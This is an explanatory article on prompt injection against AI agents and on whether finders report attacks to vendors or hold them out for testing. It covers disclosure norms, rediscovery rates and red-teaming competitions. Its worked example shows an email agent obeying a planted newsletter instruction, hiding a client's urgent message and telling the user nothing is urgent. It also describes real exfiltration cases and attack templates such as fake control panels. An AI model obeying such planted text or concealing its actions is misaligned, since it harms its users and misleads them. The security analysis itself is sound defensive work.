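# Reporting prompt injection attacks or keeping them secret for testing

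## Prompt injection, hidden test attacks and coordinated disclosure

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read while working, and the model acts on it as if the user or the company running the software had given the order. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a code repository, because an attacker can get them to send, delete or change things.

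Academics, government institutes and AI companies all look for prompt injection attacks. Whoever finds one that works has to decide whether to report it to the company, so that it can fix the weakness, or keep it secret for testing. The reason for secrecy is that an attack the product's developers have already studied is a poor test of how the product handles unfamiliar ones.

### How an injection works

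Suppose an office manager asks an email assistant each morning whether anything urgent has come in. The assistant is an agent with tools to list the inbox, open messages and mark them as read. Two messages arrived overnight. One is from a client who needs a signed contract back by five o'clock. The other looks like a shop's newsletter, but below the special offers it contains an instruction for the assistant to mark the client's message as read and leave it out of the summary.

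1. The software joins the company's standing instructions, the list of tools and the manager's question into one long text and passes it to the model.
2. The model's output is a request to open the inbox. The software carries out the request and adds both messages to the end of the same text.
3. The model continues from there. The sentence in the newsletter has the form of an instruction, and the model's next output is a request to mark the client's message as read. The software does so.
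4. The model writes its answer: nothing urgent today.

The manager sees an ordinary reply, the client's message is no longer in bold, and the deadline passes. The attacker only had to send an email, and needed no password or access to the account.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. If the user types the hostile text, the attack is a direct injection. From here on, "injection" on its own means the indirect kind. The attack string is the exact text, or sometimes the image, that makes the attack work.

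Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with a scenario much like the contract email, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They asked participants to conceal the attack as well as carry it out, because users tend to see only an agent's final answer, and the log of its tool calls is usually too long and complex for a person to check. Victims will therefore often have nothing to report. If the vendor (the company that makes or operates the agent or its model) learns of such a weakness, it will probably be from someone who went looking for it.

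Older software had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly built site runs them. The remedy is to send the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation. A model reads everything as one text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and nothing inherently separates the manager's question from the newsletter. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit.

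Developers label the parts of the text a model reads, with separate labels for the user's words, the model's own reasoning and material from tools. They train models to give tool material no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a "probe", to recover the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the label's effect.

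They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening and looked at the passages the model had originally produced as private reasoning. With the correct labels, the probe gave those passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. In that conversation, the probe's output depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the labels.

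Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and it partly predicts which attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was about 2% when the probe measured the least confusion and 70% when it measured the most.

On their account, a model could resist the newsletter in two ways. It may recognise that the sentence came through a tool and so has no authority, which would protect the user whatever the wording. Or it may have learned in training that requests of a certain kind are usually attacks, which protects the user only while attackers keep to that kind. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly work by memorising attacks. A tester who tries only familiar attacks can't tell which of the two ways the model is using.

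### Why testers keep some attacks hidden

A held-out attack is one that the tester keeps secret from the vendor, to test a defence that the vendor built without knowing about the attack. Schools keep exam papers secret until the day for the same reason. If pupils saw the paper the night before, a perfect mark may mean that they understand the subject or that they learned the answers.

Results on familiar attacks can be badly misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get a model to break its maker's rules). The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, meaning that almost no attempts made the model do what the attacker wanted. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search and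 human participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the 12 defences simply repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against that defence and one other, stock attacks from a standard test suite succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a tailored search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

That is a harder test than a held-out attack, because the attackers in that study adapted to the defence, whereas a held-out attack string is fixed in advance. If the string fails against a new version of the agent, the tester has some evidence that the defence works beyond the examples its makers had, but little evidence that it would stop an attacker who keeps trying.

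Attacks kept secret for testing also become outdated. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stresses that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular targets.

### Coordinated disclosure

People in computer security have argued for decades about what someone who knows of a flaw should do. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the process at length. CERT/CC, which wrote the guide, is a coordination centre that has handled such reports since 1988.

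A finder discovers the flaw. A reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor. The vendor checks the report, prioritizes it and prepares a fix. The vendor, the reporter or both then publish an account of the flaw, and whoever runs the affected software installs the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help when several vendors are involved, or when the reporter and vendor are in dispute. When the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, as with many AI products, it can often apply a fix for most users without any action on their part.

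An embargo is the period in which the people who know of a reported flaw keep it from the public. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes it as an informal agreement with a definite end date. It should last between a few days and a few months, and nobody may use it to put off publication indefinitely. During an embargo, the vendor knows about the flaw and is supposed to be working on a fix. An attack held out for testing is also secret, but it is kept from the vendor too and has no end date by default.

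Finders can also choose full disclosure, which means publishing everything, sometimes without warning the vendor. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, people who do this reason that customers learn how bad the problem is and can demand action, and that other researchers can reproduce the finding. But attackers can read the publication too, and there may be no fix for a while.

A finder can also tell nobody. CERT/CC do not treat this as wrong in itself, and note that the finder may be busy or the product may have reached the end of its life. But a vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and staying silent relies on no attacker finding the same flaw. CERT/CC point out that it is hard to know how often this works, because undisclosed flaws are by definition hidden.

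Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor some time before the facts become public, and aims to let defenders act without giving attackers an advantage in the meantime. The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), defines the goal as reducing the risk from exploitation of vulnerabilities. It also includes helping users protect their systems and decide where to spend on defence.

CERT/CC lists several motives for keeping a flaw secret, including trade secrets, bad press and the hope that attackers won't learn of it. Saving the flaw for use as a test is not among them, and there is little reason to do that with ordinary software. Once a programmer has fixed a bug, anyone can rerun the published attack, and if it fails, that is good evidence that the bug is gone. A prompt injection that fails when rerun is weaker evidence of a fix, because the vendor may only have trained the model to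 refuse that wording, and a paraphrase may still work.

### One attack string, two uses

If a researcher wrote the newsletter to try the trick on a test account, that researcher is a holder, meaning a person or body that has a working attack and has not told the vendor. The sentence in the newsletter reveals a flaw that lets anyone who hits on similar wording hide messages from the assistant's users. It can also be used to test the assistant, because the vendor has never seen it.

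If the researcher reports the attack sentence, the vendor can start on a fix, but next month's test with that sentence will reveal little about how the assistant handles new attacks. Keeping the sentence secret until then makes the result more informative but leaves users exposed. Schools don't face this tradeoff, because keeping an exam paper secret puts no one at risk.

Someone who keeps an attack secret can still report it later, but they can't take back a report once the vendor has read it. Taken alone, this is a reason to think before reporting. However, waiting can also cause harm that can't be undone, such as a user missing a contract deadline because of the attack.

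Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition with the contract email, says AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models (those anyone can download) to train defences, "while the held out portion preserves benchmark integrity for future evaluations."

### Who holds unreported attacks

Dziemian and colleagues collected thousands of successful attacks from 464 participants in a competition sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. A competition host has obligations to its sponsors and to everyone who relies on the resulting benchmark, which loses its value if the attacks leak. The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. They published 95 of the successful attacks, all aimed at the open-weight model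 Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model. A company may therefore not receive an attack that works on its model if the participant entered it against another company's model.

Government and independent evaluators have two jobs that can conflict. UK AISI, the British institute, says the purpose of its work with AI companies is to inform governments about the risks of AI and help leading developers strengthen their systems. Giving ministers an accurate picture requires tests that the developers have not prepared for, but helping the developers means telling them what the testers find. CAISI, the American institute, has done both. It is to receive data from the competition and plans to use it to improve its own security measurements. But when its staff found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with an injection that worked about half the time, they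 reported it immediately. OpenAI fixed it within one business day, and describes the collaboration as voluntary. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a further reason to report promptly, even if it might learn more by waiting.

Outside researchers usually have no agreement with the vendor beyond its terms of use. They may want credit, a publication or a payment from a bug bounty, a vendor's standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. Those who study defences also want unseen attacks for their own experiments. Reporting can be a nuisance. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Someone whose attack works on several companies' models generally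 has to report it to each company separately.

Reporting can also be risky. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance from American, Japanese, Dutch and British authorities, notes that researchers have faced threats over good-faith work and advises companies to promise in writing not to take legal action over such work.

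A vendor's own testers fit the definition of a holder awkwardly, since in one sense the vendor already knows about the attack. But what counts is whether the people who build the defence know, so a test team that keeps an attack from the colleagues who train the model has held it out just as an outsider would. These testers can get a fix started by telling those colleagues, and they answer to an employer that has a duty to its users but also gains from publishing low attack success rates. CISA and its partners want vendors to disclose even the vulnerabilities they discover themselves, by assigning them public identifiers and avoiding silent fixes. While the test team withholds its attack, the company is selling a product with a weakness that some of its own staff know how to exploit.

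## Deciding whether a working attack is a reportable vulnerability

Text that makes a language model misbehave is not always worth reporting. It may work only in a test set-up that no customer uses, succeed only once in hundreds of attempts, or produce nothing worse than a silly answer. Before deciding whether to report an attack or keep it secret, the holder can check whether it works on the product as customers use it, then how often it succeeds, what harm it causes and which component is at fault.

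### Four checks

Suppose the researcher who wrote the newsletter tested it on a home-made inbox connected to the same model as the office manager's assistant. The real assistant may also have a filter on incoming mail, different standing instructions, and a rule that the user must approve certain actions, any of which could stop the attack. If the researcher switched off the vendor's filters, a successful attack shows how the model behaves without other protection. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that any user is at risk.

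Many projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, run an agent that answers bug reports or reviews proposed changes. Whether an attack on such an agent would succeed depends heavily on the setup around it. An outsider has to start the agent, get text in front of the model, deceive it, and then do damage with whatever access the agent has. Most projects don't let strangers start the agent, so many attacks that look possible from a project's configuration files would fail at the first step.

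A simulation can also miss attacks that work. In one confirmed case, testers tried to get a GitHub agent to reveal its access token, a kind of temporary password. The token was not where they first looked, and a firewall blocked their attempt to send it to another website. They then got the agent to decode a copy from a settings file and post it as a comment on the project's own page, which the firewall allowed. A mock-up without that file and firewall would not have revealed the attack.

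Once the attack works on the real product, the holder should repeat it, because a model can respond differently to the same text. MITRE's *CWE-1427* recommends running the same test several times for this reason. It is the prompt injection entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. If a string works on 5% of attempts, a vendor who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing no success, and may close the report as false. With 60 tries, the vendor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The holder should therefore report how many attempts they made and how many worked. A bug bounty may set a minimum success rate, but an unreliable attack can still matter. OpenAI promptly fixed the problem that let CAISI take over ChatGPT Agent, though the attack worked only about half the time.

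The next step is to decide whether the attack does harm. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public vulnerability identifiers known as CVEs, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Impact includes giving an attacker more access or making a system less available. In one of MITRE's examples of prompt injection, a chatbot meant to explain software weaknesses instead talks like a pirate and writes a haiku about a parrot. This harms nobody, but the same weakness could let an attacker run code if the product passed the model's output to a code interpreter.

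The holder also has to confirm that the harm is real, because a model can invent convincing private data. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked other users' data. By Uzonyi's account, the report first raised doubts about whether the data was real or hallucinated, but OpenAI later accepted it and paid $2,000. A holder can avoid such doubts by planting a random code in a test account and checking whether it reaches the attacker's server.

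In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025), a bug hunter, estimates that about 95% of the time the fault lies in what the application lets the model do after the injection. For example, an attacker's email might ask an assistant to include an image in its answer, with a summary of the user's mail at the end of the image's web address. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends the summary to the attacker's server. The vendor can stop this by loading images only from a short list of trusted sites. If the injection instead makes the assistant email the summary to the attacker, the vendor needs a different remedy, such as making the user approve outgoing mail. Thacker complains that some bug bounty managers treat two such reports as duplicates because both mention prompt injection, and he advises reporters to name the route by which the data left.

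Thacker acknowledges that sometimes no such repair exists. If an AI tool reads security logs and raises alerts, an attacker who can write to the logs may cause it to ignore a real break-in. The only sure protection is for a person to review everything, which makes the tool pointless. The newsletter attack can be only partly repaired. The vendor could require approval before the assistant marks a message as read, but no permission setting can make the model mention the contract in its summary.

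Sometimes the customer is at fault. In one published attack, a GitHub agent copied the contents of a private project into a public comment, but it could reach that project only because someone had given it read access to the whole organisation. The CVE Program says unsafe default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but a well-documented change by an authorised user generally should not.

Researchers sometimes publish claims without making these checks. The finders of PromptPwnd, an early attack on GitHub agents, claimed success with four AI tools but demonstrated the attack on only one. They released no steps for reproducing the rest, so outsiders cannot check the other claims, though they may be true. Weak reports also take up the time of the people who fix software. At a forum on AI-assisted bug finding that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Stig Palmquist said open-source maintainers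 were struggling with long reports, duplicates and false positives, and asked for the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce a problem.

### Are injections more like malware?

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an April 2025 essay on the security blog mbgsec, argues that even an attack that passes every check may not belong in a private report. It recommends that researchers share individual injections publicly and quickly, as security firms share malware, and keep private reports for problems in an agent's architecture.

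The argument starts from the claim that nobody can fix prompt injection. When a vendor blocks one prompt, another turns up, often the same day. Nasr and colleagues' results mostly support this where the defence is a filter or extra training. But a vendor can also remove something the attack needs. If an assistant can't load images from unknown sites, no prompt can make it leak data by loading them. The essay's author would accept a private report about that kind of weakness. However, someone who holds an attack has usually found the attack string and a weakness in the architecture together, and the string is the proof that the weakness matters.

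The author also argues that calling an injection "fixed" gives defenders a false sense of security, since an attacker who controls an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. A vendor that blocks one sentence and announces a fix would indeed mislead people. A more honest notice would avoid this, for example by explaining that the vendor has blocked one example and that variants may still work. In practice, customers may get no notice at all. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but didn't publicise them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

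This also bears on the premise that injections are demonstrations. The author writes that every agent involves a tradeoff between power and risk, and that customers can't choose sensibly without vivid examples of what could go wrong. That is a good reason to publish, but coordinated disclosure also ends in publication. The dispute is over the months before publication, when customers are choosing products without the information. During that time, a researcher can still warn them by describing what the agent did without publishing the injection itself.

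The comparison with malware is weaker. Analysts share new malicious programs, or their hashes (short fingerprints computed from the files), instead of privately reporting each one to Microsoft or Apple. But malware samples often come from attacks that are already happening, whereas a researcher's injection may be new to attackers. A hash also lets defenders recognise a file without giving anyone a copy to run, but the hash of an attack string would be nearly useless, because changing a single letter of the string changes the hash completely. And if malware gets in through an unknown flaw in Windows, researchers report the flaw to Microsoft, whatever they do with the sample.

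In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler responds to someone who started from the same premise, that nobody can patch these attacks, but reached the opposite conclusion, that publishing the prompts helps no one and makes things considerably worse. Miessler replies that defenders benefit from understanding real attacks and that imperfect controls are still worth having. The claim that injections can't be fixed doesn't settle whether to publish them. It matters more whether attackers or defenders would learn more from the text.

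Another, simpler reply to the essay is that the vendor needs to know about a leak, whatever people call its cause. Suppose an injection gets the assistant to send the office manager's login code to an attacker. The attacker can now enter the account, just as if an ordinary programming error had leaked the code. Either way, somebody has to close the leak, cancel the code and find out who else lost one, and often only the vendor can do all of that. This is a reason to report the leak, but not to report every string that produces it, because the vendor will probably learn little about closing the leak from a tenth string that sends codes out by the same route.

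### CVEs and the weakness catalogue

Vendors and other organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign CVEs. The program's rules forbid them to base that decision solely on whether a product uses AI. They should assign a CVE to a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists, which counts against the idea that an unfixable problem can't be a vulnerability. The rules also partly support the mbgsec essay. General-purpose malicious code doesn't count as a vulnerability, although a product modified to be malicious may. Getting past a detector that is imperfect by nature generally doesn't count either, unless the detector is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. A string that merely gets past an injection filter therefore wouldn't normally get a CVE.

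EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was treated as a reportable vulnerability. Copilot can draw on a company's mail and documents, and a single crafted email could make it leak private data without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the email first evaded Microsoft's injection classifier and then got around a safeguard that removes links. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the attack an extended variant of a technique already seen in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into the address of a link to the attacker's server.

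Aim Labs, which found the flaw, told Microsoft about it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Both disclosed it publicly on 11 June. Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Leaking company data was plainly enough for a CVE, though evading the classifier alone probably would not have been.

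The mbgsec essay appeared while EchoLeak was still under embargo. Its author could fairly object that customers kept trusting Copilot with their documents during the embargo, unaware of the danger. But if Aim Labs had published in January, attackers would have had the method about four months before Microsoft finished the patch.

Other CVEs cover equally concrete failures. In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, software for building agents, a crafted prompt could switch off the step where a person approves commands. Version 0.8.0 fixed the flaw, according to GCVE's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026). Some cover much milder harms, such as the flaw in CIRCL's *OpsTree REMS through 1.0.0 Prompt Injection via RCA Chat Assistant* (2026), which let logged-in users use direct injection to make an assistant reveal its hidden instructions. In November 2026,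 CIRCL's database had 29 records under the CWE entry for prompt injection.

That small total probably misses many cases, because some may be recorded under a different weakness. MITRE suggests that an indirect injection may belong under another heading if the mistake was trusting material from a third party. Separate CWE entries cover products that fail to check a model's output and software with more privileges than it needs. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* said in April 2026 that it was still difficult to tell attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. It added that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes common in all kinds of software.

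An attack can be well worth reporting even if it never receives a CVE. Model behaviour on its own rarely gets one. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares the model to a database that runs a malicious query exactly as designed, and places the fault in the application that let the query through. NVIDIA also argues that a CVE for a model would give users little information, because all models are open to the same kinds of attack. An AI working group likewise told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its CVE policy, and generally doesn't assign CVEs for problems on its own servers. EchoLeak might well not have received its CVE under that policy.

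### Four sample cases

The easiest case is an assistant that displays links and images from its answers in a way that sends private data to an attacker's server. The application is at fault, the vendor can change it, and the report would remain valid even if the original attack string stopped working. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes an example from May 2026. Microsoft's agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak download links for the user's files.

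A string that works 5% of the time is harder to judge because the decision depends on what it does. If it leaks login codes from the real product, the holder should report it, along with the number of successes and attempts. An attacker can easily send 20 emails, and if each has an independent 5% chance, at least one will succeed 64% of the time. If the string only produces harmless output, such as a pirate haiku, it isn't a vulnerability even at a higher success rate. The 5% figure may also be imprecise. After one success in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the holder should run more tests before reporting a success rate.

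If a template, a text with blanks for the target and the action, works on many models, it probably exploits something common in how they treat text. NVIDIA's argument would rule out a CVE for each model. But a template that succeeds against bare models may fail against some of the products built on them, so the holder has to test each product separately and report the harm found in each. Two products that leak data through different code may need separate fixes and separate CVEs. The template itself is still useful as a research finding to the companies that train the models.

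Suppose a prompt injection makes an agent buy the wrong item in a simulated shop. If the tester built both the agent and the shop, nobody yet knows whether any real customer is exposed. The holder of the attack can send the result to the model's maker with a description of the set-up, but shouldn't call it a product vulnerability. If the agent is the vendor's own and runs with its usual filters and approval steps, the fake shop doesn't rule out calling it one, because a real attacker could also build a fake shop.

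## Estimating the risk to users while the attack stays secret

Someone who keeps an attack secret and tries it only on their own accounts harms nobody directly. But users are in danger if someone else finds the same attack, or another that does the same thing, and uses it before the vendor fixes the flaw. The expected harm from secrecy is the chance of that happening, multiplied by the number of users the attacker would compromise and the harm to each.

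Suppose the office manager's email assistant has 100,000 users, and an attacker who learns the newsletter trick sends it to 10,000 of them. It works 5% of the time, and the 500 victims lose an average of $200 each, or $100,000 in all. The expected loss is $1,000 if there is a 1% chance of this happening while the holder stays silent, and $50,000 if the chance is 50%. A report might not prevent the whole loss, so these figures are the most it could save.

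The harm to each victim depends mainly on what the agent can do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint rates a browser assistant that can only summarise pages as low-risk. An agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a much more valuable target. Some attacks also hurt people who have never used the agent. If an injection makes a coding agent add a backdoor to a program, everyone who installs that program is exposed.

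Someone keeping an attack secret can often make a reasonable guess at how many users it could affect and how much it could harm them. It is much harder to know whether anyone else has the attack.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

Intelligence agencies face a similar decision when they find an unpatched flaw in ordinary software. They can tell the vendor, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Secrecy is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often others find the same flaw.

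Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, covers 207 flaws that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. According to the study, other people found and published about 5.7% of the group's stockpile in a typical year, 2.8% in a 180-day period and 0.87% in a 90-day period. Over the whole 14 years, they found and published 40%.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher figures from 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties told the developers about the same flaw before it became public. The first version of the paper gave a rate of 15% to 20% a year, but some of the duplicates in Chrome's database turned out to come from a single person or from Google's automated testing. The revised figure is 12.7% overall, and ranges from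 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. That range excludes OpenSSL, where only two of 57 flaws had a second finder. OpenSSL's records are incomplete, and list only one finder for Heartbleed, a severe flaw that went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other.

The two studies disagree largely because they measured different things. RAND compared one private collection with what the public knew, so it couldn't count flaws that a criminal gang had also found and kept secret, although that is what a holder should worry about most. Herr and colleagues also missed secret finders, since they relied on reports to developers. But they counted any two people who reported the same flaw, and they studied a few popular products whose makers mostly paid for reports. RAND's flaws were of the kind a government might collect for break-ins, and may have been harder to find. Severity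 may matter too. In figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down.

The gap is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Ablon reports that a quarter of RAND's flaws became public within 18 months, or about 17% a year. Some of them may have become public without being rediscovered. But the 5.7% is a share of the whole stockpile, including flaws the group had just acquired, which others had had little time to find. For someone who has just found a flaw and wants to know how long it will stay secret, the 18-month figure is probably the better guide.

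### Turning a yearly rate into a 90-day chance

Let r be the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody has found it after t years is (1 − r)^t. The chance that somebody has is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^t

Ninety days is about 0.247 of a year, so at 5.7% a year, the chance over 90 days is 1 − 0.943^0.247, or about 1.4%. At 20% a year, it is about 5.4%. The last two rates in this table are invented to show what would happen if people found injections much faster than software flaws.

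| Yearly rate | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 1.1% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, top of the original range) | 1.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| 50% (invented) | 5.5% | 15.7% | 29.0% |
| 90% (invented) | 17.2% | 43.3% | 67.9% |

Rediscoveries are not spread evenly over the year, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. For 90 days it gives 1.4%, but RAND measured 0.87%. For the data from Herr and colleagues, the formula's figures are too low, and the error is larger. Within three months, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had a second finder, while the formula predicts 2.8% and 5.9% from the yearly rates. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came in the first month.

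Part of that early rush comes from the method, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out. But researchers also tend to look in the same places at the same time, as may have happened with Heartbleed. If a holder found an attack by trying a feature that launched last week, other people are probably trying it too, and the formula will underestimate the risk in the first few months.

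### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Nobody has directly measured how often a second person independently finds the same prompt injection. The most useful evidence comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that included the contract email. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent use tools such as email or shopping, 15 had it work on code, and eight had it operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

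Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew what they had to make the agent do. They wrote a text, saw how the agent responded, and could revise the text before submitting it for judging. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply kept the attack hidden.

Dziemian and colleagues calculated attack success rates by dividing successful attacks by all attempts, including those participants never submitted. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

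A real attacker would usually know less. Someone sending the newsletter can't normally see the manager's conversation with the assistant, and may not know the names of its tools or the identifier of the client's message. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect their models. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Some attackers could still succeed more than 8.5% of the time, because the rates average over many clumsy attempts and the competition did not test attackers who work on an agent over several turns.

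These rates are shares of attacks, so to estimate the harm, the holder also has to guess how many hostile messages an attacker would send. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even a rate of 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But most of those inputs, such as ordinary newsletters, aren't attacks, so the 0.5% doesn't apply to them.

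For every model, the number of successful attacks rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. If each model had only a few working attacks, the rise should have slowed as participants found them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had around 45 successful attacks per scenario. With so many possible texts, a second person is unlikely to write the holder's exact sentence, but someone who keeps trying has a good chance of finding another with the same effect.

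The straight line doesn't prove that participants kept finding new weaknesses, though. The organisers removed only exact copies, so an old attack with one word changed counted as a new success. For two of the models, successes rose sharply when participants discovered reusable templates.

### Whether participants found the same attacks

Dziemian and colleagues looked for such templates by using software to score how similar the successful attacks were in meaning, then grouping those that scored highly. Five groups worked in at least three scenarios.

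| Template | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake control panel for a simulated world | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Formal document declaring the usual rules void | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Rules laid out with lines and emojis to look important | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Invented settings for the agent's ethics | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless text, such as a job application, followed by commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

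A different person produced each of the first four groups. One person beat nine models in 21 scenarios by reusing the fake control panel with a few words changed. This shows how widely one person can reuse an idea, but not how soon a second person would have it. Nobody else in the analysis contributed to that group, which is mildly reassuring, though the competition lasted only three weeks.

The job application group, with nine contributors, comes closest to rediscovery in these results. But the participants may have known the same published techniques, as Dziemian and colleagues note. If so, users would be no safer, because criminals can read about those techniques too. That possibility also means the group can't show how quickly people would find an idea that only one person knew.

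Grouping attacks by how similar their text is can combine attacks that work for different reasons and separate attacks that exploit the same permission. The competition also gave everyone the same targets, whereas a real attacker has to think of a target, such as hiding a client's message, before working out how to achieve it.

A second competition produced similar evidence. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by the AI company Lambda, describes a contest in which 22 teams built automated attackers and defenders. Of 1,433 winning attacks, 46% used one of four kinds of argument, such as claiming that a manager had already approved the request. Each of the four worked in several scenarios. However, every team had to use the same language model, which could explain much of the resemblance between the attacks. The published figures also don't show how many teams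 used each argument.

Lambda also found that about 9% of the winning attacks had an almost identical version that failed, sometimes because of a single word. Someone who comes close to the holder's attack may therefore miss it on the first try, but they can easily test a few more wordings.

Research outside competitions also shows hints of convergence. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, and traces all four attacks to one underlying flaw. If so, many people are looking for attacks that exploit the same flaw. But the attacks were different, so this is not an example of several teams rediscovering an attack that someone had kept secret.

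### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the organisers ran each of 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model in this test.

How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. Of the 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models, though 44 is a small number to judge from. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on the strongest models exploit something basic in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weaker models. They caution that participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may make transfer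 look more common than it is.

This affects the holder's estimates of how many users are at risk and how likely rediscovery is. An attack that beats a very robust model may put users of several other companies' products at risk, so counting one vendor's customers would understate the exposure, though the holder would have to test each product to be sure. People who practise on weak models will seldom find an attack that beats the strongest one, but anyone who beats the strongest model probably has an attack that works on the weak ones too.

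Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally worked on, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, so a failure may have been due to chance and doesn't show that anyone had fixed the vulnerability. An attacker can also send the same text again.

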